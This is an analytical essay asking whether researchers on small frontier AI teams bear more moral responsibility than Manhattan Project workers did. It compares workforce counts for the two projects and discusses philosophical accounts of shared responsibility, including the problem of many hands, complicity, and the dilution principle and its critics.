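# Does Working in a Small Frontier AI Team Make Each Person More Responsible?

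## The claim about small teams and the ideas it uses

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed hundreds of thousands of people. Commentators often credit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them) to a few hundred researchers with rare skills. If they are right, each of those researchers may be more responsible for the outcome than an ordinary worker on the bomb was, and less able to call their own share negligible. Most of the ideas in this comparison come from a decades-long debate among philosophers and lawyers about how responsible each person is when many people produce a result together.

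It compares two figures. The first is the machinist, a skilled but ordinary Manhattan Project worker who made parts or ran equipment and set no policy. *Lester Bowls* (Sanger, 1995) contains an interview with one such man. Bowls, a former carpenter from Little Rock, arrived in 1943 at Hanford, the Washington State site where the project made plutonium. By late 1944 he was running a lathe that cut uranium into reactor slugs about eight inches long, to a tolerance of five or six thousandths of an inch.

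The second figure works on a core team, meaning the researchers and engineers whose technical decisions shape a frontier model, not the company's other staff or its suppliers. *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this kind of work. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The engineer designs experiments to make pretraining more efficient, tracks down faults anywhere from the hardware to the model's learning behaviour, and adds new capabilities to the training code. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, adds research on the model's architecture and the chance to lead small projects independently. The engineer therefore helps decide what the model will be, whereas Bowls worked to dimensions that someone else had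 set.

### The argument

Set out step by step, the case for a difference between them goes like this:

1. A few people do the decisive work on a frontier model.
2. Their know-how is scarce, so each of them is hard to replace.
3. Each therefore contributes more to the result than a worker in a huge project does.
4. Whoever contributes more to a result is more responsible for it.
5. Core-team researchers also know more about what they are making than the machinist did, and can do more to change its course.

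Conclusion: each core-team researcher is more responsible for the result than the machinist was for the bomb, and cannot plead a negligible share.

The first two steps come from discussion of the AI labour market. *Researchers united*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, relays an AI technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It adds that the number has since grown, but that very few people can push the frontier further and losing them could be fatal to a lab. At an ordinary technology company, by contrast, thousands of people could fill most roles. *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future*, an opinion column in The Blaze, goes much further and claims that a few hundred people control the direction of the whole technology.

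This is weak evidence for step 1. The figure of 100 is one unnamed person's guess at how many people have an ability, which is different from how many are actually needed to build a model. The column also treats the number of people needed as if it showed who decides what happens to the model afterwards. Someone can be essential to a training run and have no vote on the release. Anthropic describes its staff as a single cohesive team that works in close coordination during launches, and a small team may well be decisive even if no single member is.

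Step 2 has some support from a job advertisement in which Anthropic tells applicants that the knowledge they build up cannot easily be transferred. But a company that is recruiting has a reason to say this, and in the same advertisement Anthropic asks applicants to document their systems and what they have learned.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is less secure than it looks, because a person can contribute a lot to a result even if someone else would have done the same work in their place. In 1944 the physicist Ernie Wollan, at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, wanted to draw a beam of neutrons from a reactor and use a crystal to select the wavelengths. The workshop helped him alter an X-ray instrument and make a sample holder and a device for narrowing the beam. According to *Workers behind science*, a history from what is now Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the experiment would have been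 impossible without skilled machinists and welders. Perhaps any good machinist could have done the work, but someone had to do it. If contributing means doing something essential, the machinists contributed a lot, and step 3 needs some other measure by which they contributed little.

Step 4 is the main moral premise. It relies on a stronger view, which we can call "the dilution principle", that each member's responsibility is proportional to their causal contribution and so shrinks as the number of contributors grows. Critics say that much thinking of this kind rests on a "pie fallacy", the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome to be shared out.

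Step 5 is independent of the other steps. A member of a team of five may know less about the work, and have less power to stop it, than someone in an organisation of a hundred thousand. So even if steps 1 to 4 fail, step 5 could still support the conclusion that AI researchers are more responsible than machinists were. But the small size of the team would then matter little, except so far as small teams tend to be better informed and more powerful.

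### Many hands

The machinist's excuse, that so many others took part, is an example of what the political theorist Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by holding either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole responsible. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each official whether their conduct helped to cause the outcome (the causal criterion) and whether they acted willingly (the volitional criterion). Each criterion has its own excuses, and the hard part is working out when an excuse removes responsibility and when it only reduces it.

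More than thirty years later, Thompson (2014) explained in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that when only the organisation is held responsible, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each one did. His example is the American commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks, which chose not to blame individuals and instead described a "failure of imagination". A reader who wanted to prevent another failure could not tell from the report whose job to redesign.

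His remedy begins with describing the outcome more narrowly. Nobody in particular may have caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but somebody may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions while drilling the well. This matters for the comparison with AI because "the result" is a loose term in the argument about small teams, and whether a share is negligible depends on what it is a share of. A lathe operator's share of the bomb as a whole looks tiny, but the soundness of one batch of reactor slugs depended mostly on the operator's work. Likewise, a researcher's share of "the effects of AI on the world" looks very different from their share of a particular decision about how to train a particular model.

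Thompson admits that this has limits. After a disaster, we can blame everyone who deserves it and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. *The problem of many hands*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, makes this gap part of the definition. The group is jointly responsible, yet it is difficult or impossible to assign some responsibility to each member. A small team helps if the difficulty is finding out who did what, since there are fewer people to ask and fewer decisions to trace. But it is not obvious that a smaller team helps if assigning responsibility is impossible because no individual's conduct adds up to the harm.

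The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her analysis. It finds the problem at four levels. First, no one person in a company is responsible for every decision in developing its software. Second, separate groups of engineers inside and outside the company write different parts, often using code from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, it runs on hardware, so it can be hard to tell whether a fault lay in the code, the machine or the connection between the two.

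Machine learning involves even more people. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, another trains and compares versions, and another monitors the model in use. Many developers also start from a model that many people at another company built. This counts against step 1, which covers only the core team. But Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, and they don't conclude that nobody is responsible.

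Responsibility can be hard to assign even for a modest piece of software that took far fewer people than the Manhattan Project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. There were errors in the software, but also poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports. The researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

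### Complicity

A second idea, complicity, also counters the excuse that one person's share is negligible. Complicity is responsibility that comes from knowingly contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong done by or with others. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) explains that in British and American law, a person is liable for someone else's crime when they intentionally aid or encourage it. Lawyers disagree about the state of mind this requires. Some say the helper must want the crime to succeed, while others say it is enough to know that the help will make it possible. The difference could matter a great deal for a researcher who foresees a dangerous use of a model and hopes it never happens.

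Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects money from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin, and who receives far more than the assassin costs. All the donors seem liable for the murder, even though no single donation was necessary and one of them may never have been spent. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz draws a general principle from cases like this, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*: I am accountable for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz grounds this accountability in a participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part in a shared project.

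Two of Kutz's examples resemble the AI case. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. A researcher named Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that on some level she must already accept this. Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, since some people can do their work without connecting it to its uses. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her role is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution that assigns it.

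On either view, the size of the group doesn't matter. If participation is what counts, a machinist who knew that he was helping to build a bomb could not plead a negligible share any more than a researcher can (supposing, in both cases, that the project was wrong). Bowls was protected because he and his workmates did not know what they were making, which is why they called Hanford the chewing gum plant. So complicity supports the second half of the argument's conclusion, about excuses, but removes the reason for thinking that it depends on small teams.

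### What it means to be responsible

Much of the trouble in this debate comes from the several meanings of "responsible." *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated causing something, having a duty that goes with a role, being open to legal sanction and being morally responsible. Here it helps to divide moral responsibility further, into being responsible for a result and deserving blame for it.

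Suppose that a power cut destroys a week of work on a training run. The power cut caused the loss, but it can't be held to account for it. The engineer on call already had a duty to keep backups before the power cut. Her responsibility for the loss depends on whether she skipped the backup, whether she was free to do otherwise, and whether she could have foreseen what might follow. If she skipped it freely and knowingly to help a colleague who had collapsed, she is responsible for the loss but doesn't deserve blame for it. Legal liability may fall on someone else, such as her employer under a contract with a customer.

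In this report, responsibility for an outcome is the relation between a person and a result that can make blame, praise or a duty to repair fitting. It does not settle which of them fits. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman gives the example of an operator who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of a hundred. She is responsible for a death, but she deserves praise. Calling AI researchers highly responsible for what they build therefore does not accuse them of anything without a further premise about what they ought to have done.

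If a small team concentrates responsibility for harm, it also concentrates responsibility for benefits. A researcher who accepts a large share of the credit for a medical discovery made with a model cannot deny a large share of the responsibility for an accident on grounds of team size alone.

### Three dimensions

Responsibility for an outcome comes in degrees, and Kaiserman proposes that it varies along three dimensions. The causal dimension is how much a person's actions helped bring about the outcome. For example, a bomber whose fuse goes out and is relit by lightning contributes less to the resulting death than one whose fuse burns all the way down. The agential dimension is how far the person acted freely, in response to reasons. A kleptomaniac who takes a watch under compulsion causes the loss but is not responsible for it. The epistemic dimension is how far the person could have foreseen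 the outcome. Someone who walks a dog on a bright day is not responsible if lightning strikes the dog.

These ideas are fairly standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causal connection, knowledge and freedom as conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share, and Thompson's two criteria are similar. Philosophers argue a great deal about what freedom requires, but their disagreement about causation matters most directly for small teams. Porter and colleagues hold that a person must be a cause of an outcome to be morally responsible for it, whereas Kutz holds participants accountable whether or not they made a difference.

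Steps 1 to 4 of the argument concern the causal dimension, and the first half of step 5 concerns the epistemic one. The power to change a project's course is harder to classify because it bears on two dimensions. It bears on the agential dimension because people with real alternatives act more freely, and on the causal one because people who could have stopped something may contribute to it by doing nothing. The simplest alternative is to leave, and the machinist and the researcher may not have differed much in their freedom to do so. In Sanger's interview, Bowls recalls that some workers at Hanford were gone within three days.

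There is no agreed way to weigh the three dimensions against each other. If the researcher ranks above the machinist on all three, the researcher is more responsible, and no weighing is needed. But if one person did more and the other knew more, the comparison has no answer until someone specifies how much each dimension counts.

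## How many people build frontier AI and how many built the bomb

The argument about small teams usually begins with two numbers, hundreds of thousands of people for the bomb and a few hundred for frontier AI. Both have some basis, but they count different things. The larger number includes everyone who worked for the Manhattan Project, even carpenters, while the smaller one is a guess at how many people have a rare skill. To find out whether fewer people build frontier AI than built the bomb, we have to count both projects in the same way.

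### The Manhattan Project's payroll

The bomb's builders are easier to count because the project's administrators kept records. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) took his figures from a once-secret postwar report on the project's personnel, which includes monthly employment by its contractors. Contractor employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944.

Writers usually quote this peak, which is the size of the payroll at one moment. Far more people worked on the project in total. By the end of 1946 the contractors had made about 610,000 hires (Wellerstein read this figure off a graph), and more than 560,000 people had left.

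The difference comes from turnover. If a site keeps 100,000 people at work for a year and 17% of them leave every month, it has to hire 17,000 replacements a month, or 204,000 over the year. About 300,000 people will then have worked there, although never more than 100,000 at once. Construction workers at Oak Ridge did leave at a rate of 17% a month. At Hanford the rate was 20%, and three builders resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26% cited illness, 13% working conditions and 2% wages. Turnover was lower among the people who ran the finished plants at Oak Ridge, at 6.6% a month.

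Wellerstein estimated that about 485,000 people, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on the bomb by August 1945, when the United States used it. The report gives no total for that date, so he assumed that the whole project replaced about 17% of its workers each month, which came close to reproducing the known number of hires. He then subtracted everyone who joined after August 1945.

The estimate is rough. One of Wellerstein's readers pointed out that turnover may have risen after the war ended, so a single average could overstate the wartime rate. Wellerstein agreed that the rate varied a lot, reaching about 42% among Oak Ridge builders in late 1945, and said he used a smooth average because it fitted the totals best. His figures are also counts of hirings, so a carpenter who quit and later returned could appear twice. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*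 gives a similar number, more than 500,000 people over five years, without explaining the calculation.

Peak headcount is a better measure than total headcount for comparing the scale of two efforts. Turnover of 17% a month implies that the average worker stayed for about six months (Bowls, the lathe operator at Hanford, stayed longer), so half a million people did much less work than half a million permanent employees would have.

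Very few of these people worked on the design of the bomb. Most of the labour went into construction at first, and then into running the plants. A later post that links to Wellerstein's article puts about half of the 500,000 in construction. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, is barely visible on his graph even when combined with its associated sites. It had a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce.

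That number is only a stand-in for the size of the project's scientific core. It covers contractors' employees, so it may miss soldiers who worked at the laboratory. It also leaves out scientists at other sites, such as Ernie Wollan at Oak Ridge, and presumably includes many people at Los Alamos who were not scientists.

### Where "a few hundred people" comes from

Nobody has kept a comparable record for AI. The column in The Blaze takes its number from the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, who said that "only a couple hundred people in the world" had the expertise to train the most advanced models. The technologist cited by Brookings had put the number of experts nearer to 100. Other writers refer to "a few hundred people" who understand how fast AI is advancing, but that group could easily include investors and leave out working engineers.

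Executives talk in a similar way about hiring. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC that companies were competing intensely for "a very small number of people". He said they were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the few remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But he thought many more people could do such work. He said OpenAI could probably find many thousands of them, and there might be tens or hundreds of thousands in the world.

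Altman pays these people's salaries, which gives him a reason to say that they are less rare than they seem. Still, his remarks distinguish the number of researchers companies compete for, which may be tiny, from the number who could do the work, which may be large. The phrase conflates the two, and we can't infer from either how many people are doing the work now.

A frontier AI company once employed roughly a few hundred people in total. In 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. People who formed their picture of frontier AI then had good reason to think of a small team, but the companies have changed a great deal since.

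### Whole companies

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes these figures from the company's filing to go public. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Google DeepMind had around 5,600 in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to The Information's organisation chart *Google DeepMind*. There seems to be no reliable public count for Meta's AI staff or for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

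Who belongs to a laboratory is not always clear. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* that DeepMind Technologies Ltd. had about 4,013 staff in March 2026. That is some 1,600 fewer than The Information had reported a year earlier, yet Revelio also estimates that the company grew over that year. Most likely, Revelio counted one legal entity and The Information counted everyone under DeepMind's chief executive.

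That boundary has since become harder to draw. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three DeepMind engineers after Google decided in August 2026 not to appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. The engineers said the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Meanwhile, some of DeepMind's London staff were trying to form a union and disagreed with Google about which employees it should cover.

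Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI companies, warns that many OpenAI employees do support work that at Google would fall outside the AI division. Some people who work on AI at Google may also be outside that division. Companies also make different choices about what to outsource, so a headcount doesn't show how much labour a company uses.

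### Core teams

These totals include lawyers, recruiters and many salespeople, so they are larger than the core teams. Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The increase suggests that much of the recent growth has little to do with building models, although Epoch AI points out that openings are a poor guide to existing staff, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

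The closest thing to a count of technical staff comes from Zeki Data, a British data company. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in August 2026 Zeki was tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, an average of about 2,100 per company. Zeki used public information and may have missed some people. It also left out managers and executives, some of whom surely make technical decisions about models.

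The bigger problem for finding core teams, though, is that Zeki's definition is too broad. It includes all kinds of applied scientists and machine-learning engineers, even those with no say in the design of a frontier model, such as someone who adapts a finished model for a shopping service.

Author lists give much smaller numbers. Fourteen people wrote the original paper on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and 11 of them had left Meta by 2025, according to The Blaze. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, named 34 authors. These lists don't settle how many people it takes to build frontier AI. Both papers are several years old, and AlphaFold2 is a specialised scientific system. A company can also choose whether to list everyone who helped or only those who led the work, so 14 names on the LLaMA paper do not show that 14 people could have produced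 the model by themselves.

Laboratories disclose little about how many people work on pretraining, or on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. So the core team at a large company could be anywhere from a few dozen to a couple of thousand people. "A few hundred" is a plausible guess, and step 1 of the argument may well be true of a single company.

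Any count may soon be out of date. According to Zeki's data in Nolan's report, the research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, a group of 100 would grow to 1,600 in three years. The core could be growing more slowly if most of the newcomers are not in the group of senior people who still make the main decisions, but this is hard to tell from outside the companies.

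The comparison also depends on what counts as the project. Rao was talking about experts in the whole world, whereas a core team belongs to one company and works on one series of models. If the counterpart of the Manhattan Project is frontier AI as a field, its technical staff is Zeki's 20,900, about ten times the number of people at Los Alamos. Getting a small number for AI requires picking a single laboratory and explaining why the others don't count.

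### People outside the payroll

The 125,310 include an electrician who wired a building at Hanford, but the 5,300 don't include one who wires a data centre that Anthropic rents, though the two may have done much the same work. The first is counted only because the Manhattan Project's contractors built their own plants, whereas AI companies buy much of what they need from other firms.

Suppose the Army had rented its reactors and uranium plants from an outside supplier and employed only the scientists and some administrators. The Manhattan Project would then have had a payroll of a few thousand. Historians might now describe it as the achievement of a small and brilliant team, even though building the bomb would have taken just as many people.

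Counts of AI workers miss several groups. Data labellers write sample answers, grade models' answers and mark up images and text. Epoch AI's staff counts leave out part-time data contractors, so many labellers appear in no company's total. Construction workers build the data centres, technicians keep them running, and workers in chip factories make the processors. Researchers and programmers also contribute through publicly available work that companies use. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues at Google, introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors have been free to build on it since.

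There seems to be no published total for any of these groups, but Anthropic's accounts give a hint of the scale. EconoTimes reports that the company spent $3.152 billion on staff and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its future computing commitments at $637 billion. Payments to SpaceX alone could reach $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, though either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice.

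Much of this money pays for electricity, equipment and suppliers' profits, and nobody outside the supply chain knows how much becomes wages. As an illustration, if a tenth of it went to wages averaging $100,000 a year, spending at the rate of early 2026 would support about 18,000 full-time jobs, more than three times Anthropic's own staff. The number would be higher if wages were lower or made up a larger share of the spending. Some of these workers would be serving Anthropic's customers rather than helping to build new models, but the same is true of many of Anthropic's employees.

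The supply chain also affects how to interpret Anthropic's revenue per employee, which seems to favour the small-team view. The figure was $6.6 million over the year to September 2026. In a comparison of ten large American media and technology firms that Fried includes, only the chip designer Nvidia had a higher figure, at $7.2 million. Each Anthropic employee may accomplish an extraordinary amount, but both companies rely heavily on other firms' workers, who add to the revenue without adding to the headcount. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them.

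The bomb also had uncounted workers, and we have to treat them the same way. Another of Wellerstein's readers compared his figures to a count of an army that includes only the soldiers who fight. The reader thought a case could be made for 10% of the American workforce at the start of 1945 if we added the manufacturers who supplied the project and the people who housed, fed and transported its workers. The workforce was then between 53 and 56 million, so 10% would be more than five million people. The reader gave no calculation, and the figure looks too high to take literally, but the 485,000 plainly leaves out many people whose work the project needed.

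With a wide boundary, it is hard to know where to stop counting. If Vaswani and his colleagues helped to build every later language model, then the chemists who discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 helped to build the bomb, and so did their teachers. A wide boundary also takes in chip factory workers, who may spend only a small part of their time on processors for AI and the rest on chips for phones and cars. Counting each of them as a whole person exaggerates the labour that goes into AI, just as counting a carpenter who worked at Hanford for three days exaggerates the labour that went into the bomb. Hours worked would be a fairer measure than headcount, but no such figures exist for either supply chain.

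### Comparing like with like

The table sets the two projects side by side at three widths.

| Width | The bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific core | A couple of thousand at most at Los Alamos | Perhaps a few hundred at one company; an average of about 2,100 research and engineering staff per company (August 2026) |
| Whole organisation | 125,310 at the peak (June 1944); about 485,000 in total up to August 1945 | About 5,300 at Anthropic (September 2026); about 4,500 at OpenAI (March 2026); around 5,600 at Google DeepMind (March 2025) |
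| Whole supply chain | No count; more than 5 million on one reader's guess | No count; for one company, possibly several times its own staff |

The familiar contrast compares AI's core with the bomb project's whole organisation, which are in different rows of this table. The project's peak workforce was about 600 times as large as a group of 200 AI researchers, and the total number of people who worked on the bomb up to August 1945 was about 2,400 times as large. The difference nearly disappears in the top row, which compares core with core. If an AI company's core is all of its research and engineering staff, it is about the size of Los Alamos. If the core is only a few hundred people, it is several times smaller, but then we should also count only the people at Los Alamos who made the main decisions about the weapon's design.

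The middle row still shows a large difference. The bomb's peak workforce was about 24 times Anthropic's staff, or about 8 times the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (using figures from different dates). Counting everyone who ever worked on the bomb or at Anthropic would raise the first ratio to around 90 to 1, because people rarely leave Anthropic. In 2025 it gained 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, according to Nolan. But most of the increase comes from builders at Hanford and Oak Ridge who replaced other builders.

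Outsourcing probably explains much of the remaining difference, because the Manhattan Project included its construction crews and plant operators, while AI companies mostly don't include theirs. Both entries in the bottom row are guesses, so no one can say whether there is a real difference between them.

At the Manhattan Project's peak, fewer than one in fifty of the people on its payroll were at Los Alamos, while a substantial part of an AI company's staff does technical work on or close to its models. A randomly chosen AI company employee is therefore much more likely to have influenced the product's design than a randomly chosen Manhattan Project worker was. But this difference in staffing gives no reason to think that an AI researcher has a larger part in the result than a physicist at Los Alamos had.

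Step 1 of the argument therefore holds about as well for the bomb as for AI, since a fairly small group did the decisive scientific work in both cases. The comparison between the researcher and the machinist is persuasive mostly because their jobs differ, and the same difference exists within each project. Bowls had more in common with a technician in a chip factory, who also works to someone else's specification and whom nobody counts among the few hundred. Anyone who thinks the technician has only a negligible share in frontier AI should say the same of Bowls and the bomb, but this doesn't settle how the researcher compares with the physicists who designed the bomb.

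## Whether responsibility shrinks as a group grows

The claim about small teams relies on simple division. If everyone who works on a project has an equal share of the responsibility for it, each of the 485,000 people who worked on the bomb has a 1/485,000 share, and each member of an AI team of 500 has a 1/500 share. The AI team member's share is then 970 times as large.

Dividing responsibility by headcount gives strange results, even if responsibility can be divided. If we count everyone who ever worked on the project, each carpenter who quit Hanford after three days and had to be replaced made Bowls slightly less responsible for the bomb. If we count only the peak workforce, Bowls becomes almost four times as responsible, although his work was the same. Similarly, if we divide by Anthropic's whole staff, then hiring, including of salespeople, made a researcher who did the same job from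 the end of 2024 to September 2026 less than a fifth as responsible for the company's models by the end of that period as at the start.

Dividing responsibility by headcount is a crude form of the dilution principle. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, states the principle in terms of causal contribution. On this version, a physicist who solves a hard problem can have a larger share than a carpenter. But if the contributions have to add up to one whole, the average share still falls as people join, and when everyone contributes equally, each person's share is one divided by the number of people.

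### The pie

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that other people's involvement ever diminishes anyone's responsibility. He thought talk of "sharing" responsibility was misleading because it makes responsibility sound like a pie to be divided up. The title of *Shared responsibility and ethical dilutionism*, published in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy the same year, includes a name for the opposing view. In *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility* (1988), Mellema tried to separate the factors that change how responsible each person is from those that people only think do so.

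Kaiserman calls this mistake the pie fallacy. He explains that it is a mistake because a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them. To judge how responsible Bowls was, we look at what he did, what he could foresee and how freely he acted, not at how responsible the man at the next lathe was. That man can still change one of the relevant facts, for instance by slipping Bowls a drug that takes away his self-control. Bowls is then less responsible because he has lost control, not because someone else has taken on part of his responsibility.

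The fallacy is easy to commit. Kaiserman mentions a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people who feel guilty divide a pie chart among everyone who had a part in what happened. The exercise may well relieve guilt, but that doesn't show that responsibility divides.

Compensation is more plausible to divide than responsibility. If an accident costs its victims $10 million, most people think the payments should total $10 million, so one defendant pays less when another pays more. (Kaiserman disputes even this.) But owing money for a harm is different from being responsible for it, and people who are used to splitting bills may wrongly divide responsibility the same way.

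### The gang and the grain of sand

Ludwig tests the dilution principle with the example of ten men who agree to beat someone to death. Each lands the same number of equally hard blows, and the victim would have lived if any one of them had held back. If the principle is right, each man is responsible for only a tenth of a death. Yet all ten intended to kill the victim and together did so, and the principle makes none of them responsible for the whole death. It also implies that they could have reduced their blame further by recruiting more people.

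In a short essay for Indiana University, Ludwig considers an extreme case. Your rival has fallen into a pit, and you recruit a million people to drop one grain of sand each on him. If responsibility shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, you have arranged a murder for which no one is significantly to blame.

A defender of dilution can reply that someone who recruits a million helpers has done much more than drop a grain of sand, and so can bear most of the blame. By the same reasoning, the founders of an AI company don't shed responsibility by hiring staff. The objection is stronger when nobody is in charge. In the same essay, Ludwig discusses Shirley Jackson's story about a village of some 300 people who stone a neighbour to death because it is their tradition. There is no ringleader to take the blame that the villagers shed, so dilution would leave each of them with about a three-hundredth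 of the blame, far too little to make anyone guilty of murder.

Ludwig concludes that each participant is fully responsible, and he rejects two easy explanations of why. The first is that we must treat gang members this way to discourage gangs, but that would only show that it is useful to call them fully responsible, not that they are. The second is that a death can't be divided. Money can be divided, yet he thinks that ten thieves who together steal $100 million are each responsible for the whole theft, not just for $10 million.

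Ludwig's own explanation is that each member of the gang intends to do something that will result in the victim's death, given what he expects the others to do. A lone gunman also relies on things he doesn't control, such as the mechanism of the gun and a clear line of fire. Ludwig treats the other men's blows as conditions of the same kind, so each man is in the same position as someone who kills alone, even if some of them hit harder than others.

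He also rejects what he calls the absolution principle, that a member bears no responsibility at all if the result didn't need that member's contribution. Suppose the blows of any nine men would have killed the victim. The absolution principle would then clear all ten, and a gang could escape blame by bringing one man more than it needed. Ludwig imagines ten men who suffocate someone by standing on his chest, when four would have been enough. The force that killed the victim was the weight of all ten, two and a half times what was necessary, and every man's weight was part of it. (The plea that somebody else would have taken the missing man's place is a different one, since here nobody does.)

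Few people in AI intend to hurt anyone, so this reasoning matters to them only if it also covers harm that people foresee but don't intend. Ludwig argues that it does. In his example, ten men are filling an aquarium tank with buckets, and will get a bonus if they finish by noon. They notice that a toddler has fallen in, but they carry on. They don't want the child to drown, but they know it will happen. Ludwig holds each man fully responsible, because we have a duty to avoid harming people whether we mean to or not. He says the same if the men are working independently for a dollar a bucket, as long as each can see what the others are doing.

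He does divide responsibility in one kind of case. Suppose an armoured car overturns and twenty bystanders each take $1,000, knowing that the total loss will be $20,000. Each is responsible for $1,000, because they act separately and the loss is the sum of their thefts. But even here, another thief would add to the total loss without reducing the amount for which each of the others is responsible.

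It is hard to accept that every member of a group is fully responsible for what the group does. A cook at Los Alamos who knew the laboratory's purpose would then be as responsible for the bomb as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory. Ludwig admits that his conclusion may seem incredible, but he leaves out the effect of roles and authority inside organisations, which could soften it. In a note he allows that responsibility sometimes rests wholly with the person or group whose role gives them control. The Manhattan Project had many such roles, as AI companies do.

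The argument may show that nine accomplices don't reduce a killer's responsibility to a tenth, but it doesn't rule out a smaller reduction.

### Sharing out a rescue

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the same arithmetic in cases where people do good. He calls it the share-of-the-total view, according to which people who produce a benefit together each produce a share of it.

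Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift and save them. Four people are ready to help, and you can either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the lives saved are divided equally among the rescuers, your share from joining is twenty, so on this view you should join. But the four would have saved the miners without you, so if you join them, ten people die needlessly.

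Now suppose only three others are available, so the miners will die unless you join. This time you could save fifty people elsewhere instead. Your share of the rescue would be only twenty-five lives, so on this view you should go elsewhere, and fifty more people would die than if you had joined.

| Others available | Your share if you join | Lives you could save alone | Total saved if you join | Total saved if you leave |
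|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Three | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Parfit tries to repair the view by counting how your arrival changes the others' shares. With four others available, your arrival cuts each of their shares from twenty-five lives to twenty. Subtracting their combined loss of twenty lives from your own share of twenty leaves nothing, which is the right answer. With three others, your arrival raises each of their shares from nothing to twenty-five. Adding their combined gain of seventy-five lives to your own twenty-five gives a hundred. But the same calculation applies to each of the others, so four people now count as saving a hundred lives each, although only a hundred miners were in danger. The repaired calculation works because its results are no longer shares of the lives saved. Parfit advises forgetting about shares and comparing what will happen if you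 act with what will happen if you don't.

Parfit is asking what people should do, while the dilution principle is about how responsible they are afterwards, so his argument damages the principle less than it may seem to. Someone could follow his advice when choosing and still divide the credit later. But the credit would then be oddly out of line with the advice, since a rescuer on whom a hundred lives depended would get credit for only twenty-five.

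Parfit's own method has trouble with a case in which two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made things worse, given what the other did. He therefore adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He counts only the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, so that uninvolved people are left out.

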